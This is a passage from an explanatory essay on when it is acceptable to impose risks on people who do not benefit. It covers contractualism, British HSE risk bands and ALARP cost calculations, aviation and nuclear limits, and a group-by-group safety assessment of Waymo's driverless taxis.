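1. **Somebody must gain more than the risk costs.** This allows B, and it would let the company endanger anyone for a large enough gain to others.
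2. **The exposed person must gain more than the risk costs.** This protects the villagers, but it would stop nearly all traffic, because a pedestrian gains nothing from most of the cars that pass.
3. **People may also exchange the same risk.** Two drivers may endanger each other, since both benefit from being allowed to drive. But this doesn't cover exchanges of different risks. One town may breathe fumes from a factory that supplies a second town, which breathes fumes from a factory that supplies the first.
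4. **The exposure must belong to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.** This covers the two towns. It would also allow a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society.
5. **The system must also be equitable.** Exposed people can demand a fair share of its advantages.

Option A passes easily, since each user accepts a risk priced at £2 and saves £50. Whether Option B passes depends on what counts as the system.

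Whether a villager who has never used AI benefits from the system depends on what counts as the system. If it is the heating scheme, she gets nothing from it and B is unacceptable. If it is AI in general, she may benefit without knowing it because her hospital uses AI to read scans, or AI may have brought her nothing but more convincing fraud. If it is modern technology as a whole, she almost certainly benefits, because that includes vaccines and clean water. But the company would then be justifying its risk with vaccines that other people developed, and every other company could do the same.

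Steigleder makes the related objection that it is hard to tell whether the claimed exchange of risks is even. The exchange between drivers also leaves out pedestrians and cyclists who never drive.

One way to make the criterion more definite is to ask what would happen to the villager if many companies exposed her to such risks. If a thousand companies each gave her a one-in-a-million risk of death, her chance of dying would be about 0.1%, and she might share in the benefits of some of their technologies. If each gave her a one-in-a-thousand risk, her chance of dying would be about 63%, and hardly any benefits could make that worthwhile. On this reading, Hansson's criterion can allow small risks to people who gain nothing from AI, as long as they gain from the wider freedom to take risks of that size. It would almost certainly forbid B. Hansson calls the criterion preliminary. Anyone who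 relies on it should state which system of risk-taking they mean.

### Justifying a policy to each person

Contractualism turns the demand for individual justification into a general theory of right and wrong. In T. M. Scanlon's 1998 version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, and they can't reasonably reject it if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of killing one man, Bob, to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob's objection is stronger than any one of theirs, and they can't add their objections together, so killing him is wrong.

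That case is easy because the harm is certain. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, examines contractualists' attempts to avoid adding up harms, and stresses that in real life nobody can be certain beforehand that an act will harm anyone. Contractualists therefore have to decide how strong a complaint against a risk is. Some judge a policy by the prospects it gives each person beforehand (the ex ante view), while others judge it by the losses someone will actually suffer (the ex post view). Scanlon started with the ex post view and later moved to the ex ante view.

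On the ex ante view, a complaint shrinks with the probability of harm. A villager's complaint against B is a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death, but a thousand times as strong as any user's complaint about the risk in A. Contractualists don't usually put prices on complaints, but the analyst's figures give a rough idea of their size. The villager stands to lose £2,000, while a user would lose only £50 if the company dropped the system. The villager's complaint is therefore stronger, and B would be unacceptable even if there were a billion users. Option A is acceptable because every user can expect to gain. B would become acceptable if it were the only way to give each user something worth £5,000, because a user would then have more to lose than a villager.

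The view is less clear about small risks to people who gain nothing. The standard case is Jeb, an Amish farmer who has no use for air travel but lives under a flight path, where falling debris might hit him. Endörfer argues that Jeb can't reasonably object on the ex ante view, because a remote risk is a smaller burden than giving up air travel would be for a passenger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism says that Jeb's objection seems reasonable even before anything falls on him. It suggests a reply similar to Hansson's, that Jeb benefits from a society where everyone is free to pursue their own goals, including his own way of life. This reply is fair when the risk is one in a million but poor when a villager faces a risk of one in a thousand.

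On the ex post view, the complaint keeps its full strength. Whoever dies will have lost far more than any user saves, and it doesn't matter that nobody yet knows who that will be. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable when each of *n* people has roughly a 1/*n* chance of suffering it. Both heating options meet that test exactly, so both are wrong on this view. The test is a little loose, because Endörfer also describes a foreseeable harm as one that someone is nearly certain to suffer, and here that chance is only 63%. In its strict form, the view would also forbid driving and flying, although Endörfer argues that guaranteed compensation for victims would allow many such activities.

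Johann Frick's vaccine case is the best argument for judging beforehand. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves every child with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of death. About 1,000 children would die with the second vaccine, so the ex post view requires the first. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, scores full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The risky vaccine then gives each child an expected score of 9.99, so a parent thinking only of their own child would choose it. The ex post view therefore rules out the vaccine that, as far as anyone can tell in advance, is best for every child.

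The same reasoning supports option A, which every user has reason to want, but not option B, because no villager would choose that risk for her own sake.

### When ignorance weakens a complaint

Rüger finds the vaccine argument forceful but rejects the ex ante view because it makes too much depend on what the decision-maker doesn't know. In Rüger's example, a villain has shut 26 hostages in glass boxes and forces a bystander to choose between two targets. Shooting at the one box made of ordinary glass would kill the hostage inside. Shooting at the other 25, which have thicker glass, would disfigure the hostages but not kill them, lowering each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. When the bystander can see who is in the weak box, contractualists of both kinds would spare that person.

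Suppose the boxes are opaque, so that each hostage has a one-in-26 chance of being in the weak one. Each hostage's expected loss is 10/26 = 0.38 points from shooting at the weak box and 25/26 × 0.5 = 0.48 points from shooting at the others. Under the ex ante view, the right choice is now to kill the hostage in the weak box, even though the only change is that the bystander can't see inside the boxes.

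An AI developer can be in the same position. In the earlier example of a model that reads scans, patients with a rare condition had a 20% chance of a missed disease, while the average was 0.3%. A developer that never sorted its results by condition could tell every patient that the risk was 0.3%, and on the ex ante view nobody would have a strong complaint. Frick defends this view by arguing that people can expect a decision-maker to spend only a limited amount on learning more about their particular case. That seems right, but then a developer may rely on the average only after a reasonable search for people at higher risk. Sorting test results by group is usually cheap, so few developers could justify skipping it because of the cost.

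Other contractualists have tried to repair the theory itself. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints for objective chance but not for ignorance. If a flaw in the heating software were certain to kill whoever lived in one particular house, that villager would have a full-strength complaint even before anyone knew which house it was. Rüger doubts that objective probabilities of this kind exist, and without them there would be nothing to discount. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, considers how people's lives turn out, but counts the burden of living under a risk as well as the harm itself. This should make B worse than A, because each villager lives under a far greater risk in B.

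A third repair uses both perspectives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ambulance policies that Frances Kamm compared. Many people would let a city's ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian killed. But they would reject a rule against braking for a pedestrian in the road, even if braking meant that five patients died. Similarly, a company with good reason to choose option A would still have to shut off a boiler once it learned that gas was filling a particular house.

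### Choosing between the principles

A decision-maker can use more than one principle. Cost-benefit analysis is a useful first screen, because a risk whose total harms exceed its total benefits is hard to defend. The next step is to search honestly for groups at higher risk, identify the exposed person with the worst prospects, and ask what justification that person could accept. In the heating example this is enough to reject B, because A gives the users the same savings and leaves nobody with a comparable complaint. The choice is much harder when B is the only way to provide a large benefit.

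| Principle | What the decision-maker needs to know | What it rules out | The heating example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | The total gains and losses, and a price for a life | Options that cost more in total than they bring | Allows both and ranks them equally |
| Weighted cost-benefit analysis | How well off each group is, and how much extra weight to give the worse off | Options whose weighted costs exceed their weighted benefits | Allows both; ranks B lower only if the villagers are worse off |
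| Strict right against risk | Whether an act raises anyone's chance of harm without their agreement | Nearly all ordinary activity | Forbids B, and A unless every user agrees |
| Right against risk without sufficient reason | Whether whoever acts can control the risk, and what justifies it | Serious, poorly controlled risks without a special justification | Allows A if the users agree; forbids B unless the villagers agree or the company has another sufficient reason |
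| Fair system of risk-taking | What each exposed person gains from the system, and where the system ends | Exposure that doesn't work to a person's advantage, or denies them a fair share | Allows A; almost certainly forbids B |
| Contractualism, judged beforehand | Each person's chance of harm and expected gain | Policies that give one person a heavier expected burden than anyone would bear under an alternative | Allows A; forbids B |
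| Contractualism, judged by actual losses | Whether someone will foreseeably suffer harm, and how severe it will be | Policies that will foreseeably kill someone for the sake of smaller gains to others | Forbids both, unless compensation can answer the victim's complaint |

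## Setting a numerical limit on risk

Most of the principles above let a company expose bystanders to some risk for other people's benefit, but none gives a numerical limit. An engineer deciding whether a machine is safe enough to switch on needs one. Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to derive one from people's behavior and stated views, and regulators have ended up choosing it themselves.

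### Inferring a limit from behaviour

In 1969 the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring acceptable risk from accident statistics. He assumed that society had settled, by trial and error, on a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities, so past deaths would show what balance people accept. He estimated the risk and monetary value of several activities, plotted one against the other, and drew separate curves for voluntary and involuntary risks.

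Otway and Cohen (1975) summarise the results in *Revealed Preferences*. People seemed willing to accept risks about 1,000 times greater when the risks were voluntary, as in skiing, than when they were involuntary. Acceptable risk also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would lead people to accept about eight times the risk. People seemed to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease.

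Otway and Cohen then refitted Starr's data and got different curves. Risk rose with about the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities and the sixth power for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve rested on only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit to measure. The refitted curves crossed, so they did not differ by a constant factor of 1,000. The benefit estimates were equally unreliable. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American by estimating how much national output depended on it, while an estimate based on the industry's own output would have been at most $100.

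The main objection to Starr's method is that people put up with many things they don't find acceptable, and better data would not remove it. A miner who takes a dangerous job because the town has no other work hasn't endorsed the danger, and may not have known how great it was. Accident records include the deaths but not the alternatives people had or what they believed about the danger. The method would therefore turn any long-standing unfairness into a standard for new technology.

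### Asking people directly

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues instead used a questionnaire, asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The participants generally considered current risks too high. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that later surveys found the same for most activities, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption of an optimal balance.

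When people said what risks they would accept, they allowed more risk from activities they thought more beneficial, as Starr had claimed. But voluntariness was only one of several influences. Slovic and colleagues found that people also cared whether a risk was familiar, whether they could control it, whether it could cause a catastrophe and whether it fell on people fairly. Experts' ratings of "risk" closely followed the number of deaths per year. Lay people could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but their idea of risk included more than deaths.

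Surveys also have weaknesses, because respondents can call for safer cars without giving anything up to get them, and 76 members of a civic organisation aren't a representative sample of a country. The answers are more useful for learning what exposed people object to than for setting a limit.

### The three British bands

The best-known numerical limits come from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates dangers from work. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extends to all industries a framework first published for nuclear power stations in 1988. The framework divides risks into three bands, with limits expressed as an individual's chance of death per year.

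| Band | Workers | Members of the public | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing further, though the duty to take reasonably practicable precautions remains |

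The framework combines principles that philosophers tend to treat as competing. The upper limit gives each person a right to some protection, however much others would gain by removing it. Below that limit, whether a risk is acceptable depends mostly on costs and benefits. In all three bands, HSE also expects companies to follow established good practice, whatever their risk estimates.

The lower boundary of one in a million is based on a comparison with a person's overall risk of death, which averages about one in 100 per year over a lifetime. A risk at the boundary increases that overall risk by about one part in 10,000.

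HSE calls these figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in British construction was about one in 21,000, well below even the limit for the public. A risk can also be low on average and still call for action. Gas accidents killed about one person in 1.5 million per year in the late 1990s, which would count as broadly acceptable. But some of the danger fell on tenants whose landlords had skipped a simple safety check to save money, and HSE took enforcement action against those landlords.

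### Why the public has a stricter limit

A falling crane is as deadly to a passer-by as to a builder, so differences in injury don't explain why the public's limit is ten times stricter than the limit for workers. HSE "judged" that the limit should be an order of magnitude lower for people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", rather than calculating the factor of ten from accident data. Workers get wages for the work that endangers them, and usually some training and a say through safety representatives, while a neighbour may get only a small share of whatever the country gains.

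Starr had suggested the same upper limit of one in 10,000 for the public's risk from nuclear power. The reason, quoted in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025), was that people normally accept everyday risks of about that size. The British ratio between workers and the public is far smaller than Starr's 1,000, perhaps because a job is less voluntary than skiing.

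The one-in-a-million boundary is the same for both groups, so who benefits apparently stops mattering once a risk is small enough. This is close to what Hansson's fair system of risk-taking would allow. If the heating plant's one-in-a-thousand chance of death for each villager were a yearly risk, it would be ten times the public limit.

The public limit is still crude, since it treats customers the same as bystanders who gain nothing. HSE makes finer distinctions elsewhere. It advises planners to refuse most new housing near a chemical plant if residents would face a risk of more than ten in a million per year, which is ten times stricter than the general limit. Refusing permission for new houses costs much less than altering an existing plant and housing estate. HSE applies different criteria to schools, hospitals and old people's homes because the people in them are more vulnerable.

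### Working out what is reasonably practicable

Most British decisions fall in the tolerable band, where a company must keep reducing the risk until the next precaution costs too much. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the court held that an employer may refuse a practicable precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. As HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* explains, a company may treat a precaution as not worth taking if:

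cost ÷ (deaths prevented × value of preventing a death) > disproportion factor

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives the value as £2,264,000 per fatal injury in 2025 prices. About three quarters of this represents the loss of life itself, and the rest is financial, such as lost output. The disproportion factor has no official formula. HSE uses rules of thumb that go back to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They allow a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

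Suppose a port lets an AI system drive its container trucks, which can be expected to kill one person every 50 years. Better sensors would halve that rate and cost £1.2 million over a 20-year life. They would prevent 0.2 expected deaths:

0.2 × £2,264,000 = £452,800

£1,200,000 ÷ £452,800 = 2.65

The cost is 2.65 times the benefit. Whether the port may refuse the sensors depends on whom the trucks endanger. The table shows three versions of the port, each with the same number of expected deaths.

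| People at risk | Each person's risk per year | Factor | Most the port would have to spend | Must it buy the sensors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 dock workers | 1 in 25,000 | 3 | £1,358,400 | Yes |
| 10,000 ferry passengers who cross the port road | 1 in 500,000 | 2 | £905,600 | No |
| 250 residents of a lane that the trucks use | 1 in 12,500 | 10 | £4,528,000 | Yes |

The residents get the most protection because they are members of the public and their risk is close to the limit. The passengers get less protection than the workers, even though they earn nothing from the trucks, because each passenger's risk is so small. The factor therefore depends on both who bears a risk and how concentrated it is.

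Small changes to the inputs can reverse the answer. If the port pays for the sensors at the start and discounts later safety benefits by 1.5% a year, the highest rate the checklist allows, the benefit falls to about £389,000 and the ratio rises to 3.1, just over the workers' factor. But HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, so such a small margin wouldn't be a convincing reason to refuse the sensors.

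Preventing injuries can be worth more in total than preventing deaths. HSE values an injury that keeps someone off work for at least a week at £45,600. Preventing one such injury a year would be worth £912,000 over 20 years, about twice the value of the deaths prevented. If the sensors did this as well, the total benefit would exceed the cost, so in all three versions the port would have to buy them even without a disproportion factor.

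HSE also restricts what the calculation can justify. A company can't use it to defend an intolerable risk, or to avoid established good practice unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective. The company may count only its own costs. A developer whose safety filter blocked some useful answers could presumably count lost sales, but not its users' inconvenience. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's document on hazardous installations, adds that any risk that a measure moves onto other people counts against it. If the port protected its workers by sending the trucks down the residents' lane, it would have to subtract the extra danger to the residents from the benefit to its workers.

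### Limits for aircraft and reactors

Regulators derived aviation's limit of one occurrence per billion flight-hours for each type of catastrophic failure from the accident record. Large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators required new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed about 100 possible catastrophic failures per aircraft and divided the allowance equally among them.

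The one-in-a-billion limit therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. If system failures caused one fatal crash per ten million flight hours, a passenger who flew 100 hours a year would have about a one in 100,000 chance each year of being in one, which is within the British tolerable band.

Nuclear regulators set limits per reactor. According to *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, American operators must show that the annual chance of damage to the reactor core is below one in 10,000, and that of a large release of radioactivity below one in a million. If a core is damaged but the radioactivity stays contained, the operator bears most of the loss. A large release reaches the neighbours, so the stricter limit protects people outside the plant. France's limit for core damage is ten times stricter than America's.

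A limit per reactor doesn't cap the total risk. If 100 reactors only just met the American limit, one would suffer core damage every century on average. With 1,000 reactors, it would happen every ten years.

In Britain, nuclear operators rely more on the ALARP argument than on fixed numbers, and the government now thinks the results have become too cautious. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define tolerable risk. In a March 2026 statement to UK Parliament, ministers promised an independent panel to review how regulators and industry interpret the framework. In *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026), the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects new methods to be fully in use by mid-2027. The dispute shows that a vague limit can also hurt beneficiaries, who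 pay for precautions that a clear limit might not require.

### At least as good as the old system

French railway engineers avoid choosing an absolute number by requiring a new system to be *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or overall at least as good as the comparable system it replaces. The old system's record sets the limit, so nobody has to put a price on a life. HSE has a similar but looser aim, that its decisions should "improve or at least maintain standards".

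A rule that a new system must be safer overall still allows it to shift risk between people. Suppose doctors' dosing errors kill four of a hospital's 200,000 patients, with the risk spread evenly, and an AI system's errors would kill three. The AI system is safer overall. But if all three deaths would be among the 2,000 patients who take one unusual drug, the risk to those patients rises 75-fold, from one in 50,000 to one in 667. A rule that compared the risk to each group separately would reject the system.

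Khlaaf and West, who write about military AI, reject human performance as a yardstick altogether. They argue that AI errors differ unpredictably from human errors, so similar averages can hide very different dangers. This is a good reason not to rely on a single average, but a weaker objection to a comparison that covers each exposed group and considers how many people one fault could harm at once. The hospital's patients have to get their instructions from some source, so they would want to know which one causes fewer deaths.

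### Events that kill many people

Limits on individual risk don't control societal risk. For example, two plants might each be in a town of a million people. Accidents at the first kill one resident a year, while an explosion at the second kills 10,000 residents once every 10,000 years. Each resident's risk of death is one in a million per year in both towns, so both plants meet the same individual limits.

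Engineers show the difference with a frequency-number curve, or FN-curve. For every number *N*, they plot how often the plant is expected to have an accident that kills *N* or more people, and check whether the curve stays below a limit line. HSE fixes one point on the line for major industrial sites, where an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is more likely than one in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from a study of the chemical and oil installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

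To extend the line to other numbers of deaths, engineers commonly use:

highest tolerable frequency = *C* ÷ *N*^*a*

If *a* is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Canvey Island then gives *C* = 0.01, and accidents that kill 10,000 or more people must have a probability below one in a million per year. The second plant's explosion is 100 times too frequent. If *a* is 2, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times rarer.

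People disagree about how large *a* should be. Those who favour a higher value think a disaster does more damage to society than the same number of separate deaths. Others answer that a person who dies in a crowd matters no more than one who dies alone. Slovic and colleagues point out that extra weight on large accidents takes money from the prevention of small ones. They also doubt that any formula based only on deaths can work. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor killed nobody immediately, but it changed the whole American nuclear industry because people took it as a warning of worse to come. A single death caused by an AI model could be a similar warning if every copy of the model has the same flaw.

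HSE says its criterion, which was based on the risk at Canvey Island, may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush at a stadium. Applying it to AI would be hard to justify.

### What is lost in the transfer to AI

AI has no settled unit of exposure. Aircraft risk is stated per flight-hour and reactor risk per reactor-year, but a chatbot's risk could be stated per request, per user or per model. If a chatbot makes one fatal error per billion requests, that sounds like the aviation standard. A user who sends ten requests a day would then face a risk of about one in 274,000 per year, which HSE would call tolerable for the public, but a service handling a billion requests a day would cause an average of one death a day. People can also be harmed without sending any requests, as when a criminal uses the chatbot to defraud or attack them.

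AI also has a short failure history. Aviation regulators could start from millions of flying hours, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months, and the old model's record may not apply to the new one. Tests can't fill the gap for very rare failures, as the rule of three showed. The ALARP calculation needs a reliable probability as much as the limits do. In an HSE example using 2003 values, a plant has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the company would have to spend only up to about £93,000 to eliminate that risk over 25 years. If the true chance were one in 1,000, it would have to spend up to about £9.3 million. For many AI risks, nobody can say which of two such estimates is closer to the truth.

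A general-purpose model also has too many uses for a single risk limit. An error rate that is harmless in recipes could be intolerable in prescriptions. Ziosi and colleagues note that the abilities of frontier models depend on the prompts and tools people use with them. They describe methods for foreseeing misuse as immature, and find that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

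Harms to rights are the hardest to count. HSE has numerical criteria only for deaths, and even for those it finds no agreed way to weigh a child's death against an old person's. A regulator could count the job applicants that an AI system rejects because of their race, but a limit of one in 10,000 would imply that a company may discriminate that often. People generally think a company must not discriminate, so a count is more useful for detecting discrimination than for setting an allowed rate.

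### The case for setting numbers anyway

A company that sets no limit still accepts whatever risk remains when it stops spending on safety, and nobody outside the company can see that level of risk or object to it. If the company publishes a numerical limit, the people exposed can at least see how much risk it has accepted on their behalf, and an auditor has a figure to check.

It also matters who publishes the limit. In the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries, Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies must show they meet the definition. AI developers mostly govern themselves. Khlaaf and West argue that these developers have filled a gap left by governments with limits that suit their own interest in rapid adoption. They cite Starr's view that in a democracy technical experts should estimate risks and leave the decision to society.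 Waiting for governments to act also carries risk. The United States introduced safety rules for federally owned dams only in 1978, after several had failed.

The usual objection, that numerical limits for AI would be false precision, is fair for a single figure covering a whole chatbot but much weaker for a narrow use. For example, a regulator could limit the yearly risk of a fatal dosing error for the most exposed group of patients, and set a separate limit for faults that affect many hospitals at once. Where risk estimates vary tenfold, it could require even the highest credible estimate to fall within the limit. It could prohibit discrimination outright. For dangers that nobody can yet estimate, developers replace numerical risk limits with substitutes such as capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do.

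The British limits rarely stop projects because good practice already keeps risk in most industries far below them. AI has little established good practice, so a numerical limit would probably stop more projects than it does in construction or mining, and developers would have more reason to dispute where it is set.

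## A worked assessment of driverless taxis, group by group

Driverless taxis are a good test of these principles and limits because they have driven hundreds of millions of miles among people who gain very different amounts from them. Passengers choose the ride, but pedestrians, cyclists, people in other cars, road workers and emergency crews encounter the taxis whether they want to or not. Human taxi drivers compete with the driverless ones for fares. The operator both decides and benefits, although a regulator can stop it.

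### How many miles would be enough

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out for the research organisation RAND how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet could show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than that if it drove this far without a death:

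3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

At the time, no developer had logged much more than a million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed over 12 years to reach 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before launch.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since covered almost that distance on public roads. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas up to June 2026. At its reported rate of four million miles a week, the total was probably near 360 million by early December. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, gives a national death rate of 1.20 per 100 million miles for 2024. Because that rate is higher than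 before, the required distance has fallen slightly, to 250 million miles.

Even so, Waymo hasn't clearly passed RAND's test, because the test allows no deaths. One death raises the required distance to about 395 million miles, and two raise it to 525 million. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found no fatal crashes in the federal reports for 2021 to 2024. But in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who was thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The Waymo may not have been at fault, but RAND's calculation counts deaths regardless of fault. Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately, and says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison in its own cities.

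### What the crash comparisons show

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they allow firmer conclusions. The table compares Waymo's crashes up to June 2026 with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The 95% ranges are calculated from the crash counts using the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates. They leave out uncertainty in the human figures, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

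| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |
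| Rear-end injury crash between vehicles | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

These are large reductions, and chance can't explain them. But Waymo produced the comparison and had to choose what to compare. It took human crash rates from police reports, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. It also raised the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

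The best independent check is by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. They read the reports that operators must file with the federal regulator and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The same Poisson method gives a range of about 60% to 76% for this reduction. The researchers still depended on Waymo for the mileage and the descriptions of the crashes.

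The two comparisons differ widely in San Francisco, where Waymo finds 90% fewer injury crashes and the IIHS finds only 35% fewer crashes of the kind people report. They cover different years and kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may have affected the IIHS figure. The gap is even wider in Austin, where Waymo finds 84% fewer injury crashes and the IIHS finds a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers'. But Collision Repair Mag notes that the IIHS figure for Austin is based on only about 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have had roughly two crashes in that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result by about half.

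Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes from 2021 to 2024 and found that 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, against 66% of those with human drivers. About half of the driverless crashes involved a vehicle with nobody inside. Among those with a passenger aboard, 44% injured someone, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people in cars does mean fewer people are hurt, but it doesn't help a pedestrian whom the car hits. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, and the pedestrian and cyclist figures also support it.

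Another objection is that the average human driver is too easy to beat, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo has simulated a sober, attentive driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It can, however, compare its taxis with newer cars. In a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, the taxis had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent models, so the fact that the taxis are newer vehicles explains little of the difference.

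None of these results applies to other companies, so a regulator licensing a competitor would need a new assessment. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, knew of no other operator that had published enough data for a rigorous comparison.

### From crash rates to people's risk

The reductions in the table are per mile driven by a Waymo, so how much they lower a person's risk depends on how much of the nearby traffic is driverless. Passengers get the full benefit on every ride. Waymo doesn't report their injuries separately, but airbags deployed in its own vehicles 95% less often than in human-driven ones.

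A pedestrian benefits much less. If driverless taxis replaced 1% of the car miles in a city, and the replaced miles were as dangerous as the rest, a pedestrian's chance of injury by a car would fall by about 0.93%. The chance would fall by about 0.86% for a cyclist and 0.82% for a motorcyclist. These gains are small, but all three groups get them without paying or agreeing to anything.

They also depend on the taxis replacing human driving. A passenger who would otherwise have taken a train adds a car to the road, which creates a small risk for everyone nearby. A service that replaced no human driving would add crashes however small it was, so Waymo is wrong to argue that its service could increase crashes overall only by raising the total miles driven by more than 80%. The overall effect depends on how many miles the taxis drive for each human-driven mile they replace, including empty miles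 between customers. On the table's figures, injury crashes would rise overall only if that ratio exceeded about 5.6. For rear-end crashes the limit is only 1.9, so the people most likely to lose from extra empty driving are those in the cars around the taxi.

The company's announcement that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury relies on the same assumption. Waymo subtracted its own injury crashes from the expected number and assumed at least one injured person in each crash avoided. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the difference would be about 510. Both numbers depend on an estimate of what would have happened if average human drivers had driven the same miles.

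### The groups missing from the figures

The table has no row for road workers and emergency crews, although the most serious recent complaints about Waymo concern them. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo says nobody was hurt at the construction site and there was no collision.

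Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California. The DMV acted because cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, likewise finds that software fixes haven't always solved the company's problems.

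Waymo's 82% reduction in injuries doesn't resolve the DMV's concern about road workers. The comparison excludes freeways, and nobody has published how often the taxis encounter construction zones or how often human drivers enter these zones by mistake. Without those numbers, we can't tell whether the danger to road workers has risen or fallen.

The figures include children only as part of larger groups. There were only seven pedestrian injury crashes in all, so we could learn little about children even from a complete breakdown by age. Federal investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

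For taxi drivers, the main harm is lost income, which crash statistics don't measure. If a full-time driver covers about 1,000 miles a week, Waymo's four million miles are the work of about 4,000 drivers, although some of those trips might not otherwise have happened. Taxi drivers presumably get the same reduction in crashes as other motorists, but few would consider that fair compensation for lost income.

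### How a falling total can hide a rising risk

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a city compares injury crashes per 100 million miles before and after driverless taxis replace human-driven ones.

| Group injured | Human taxis | Driverless taxis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 300 | 60 | −80% |
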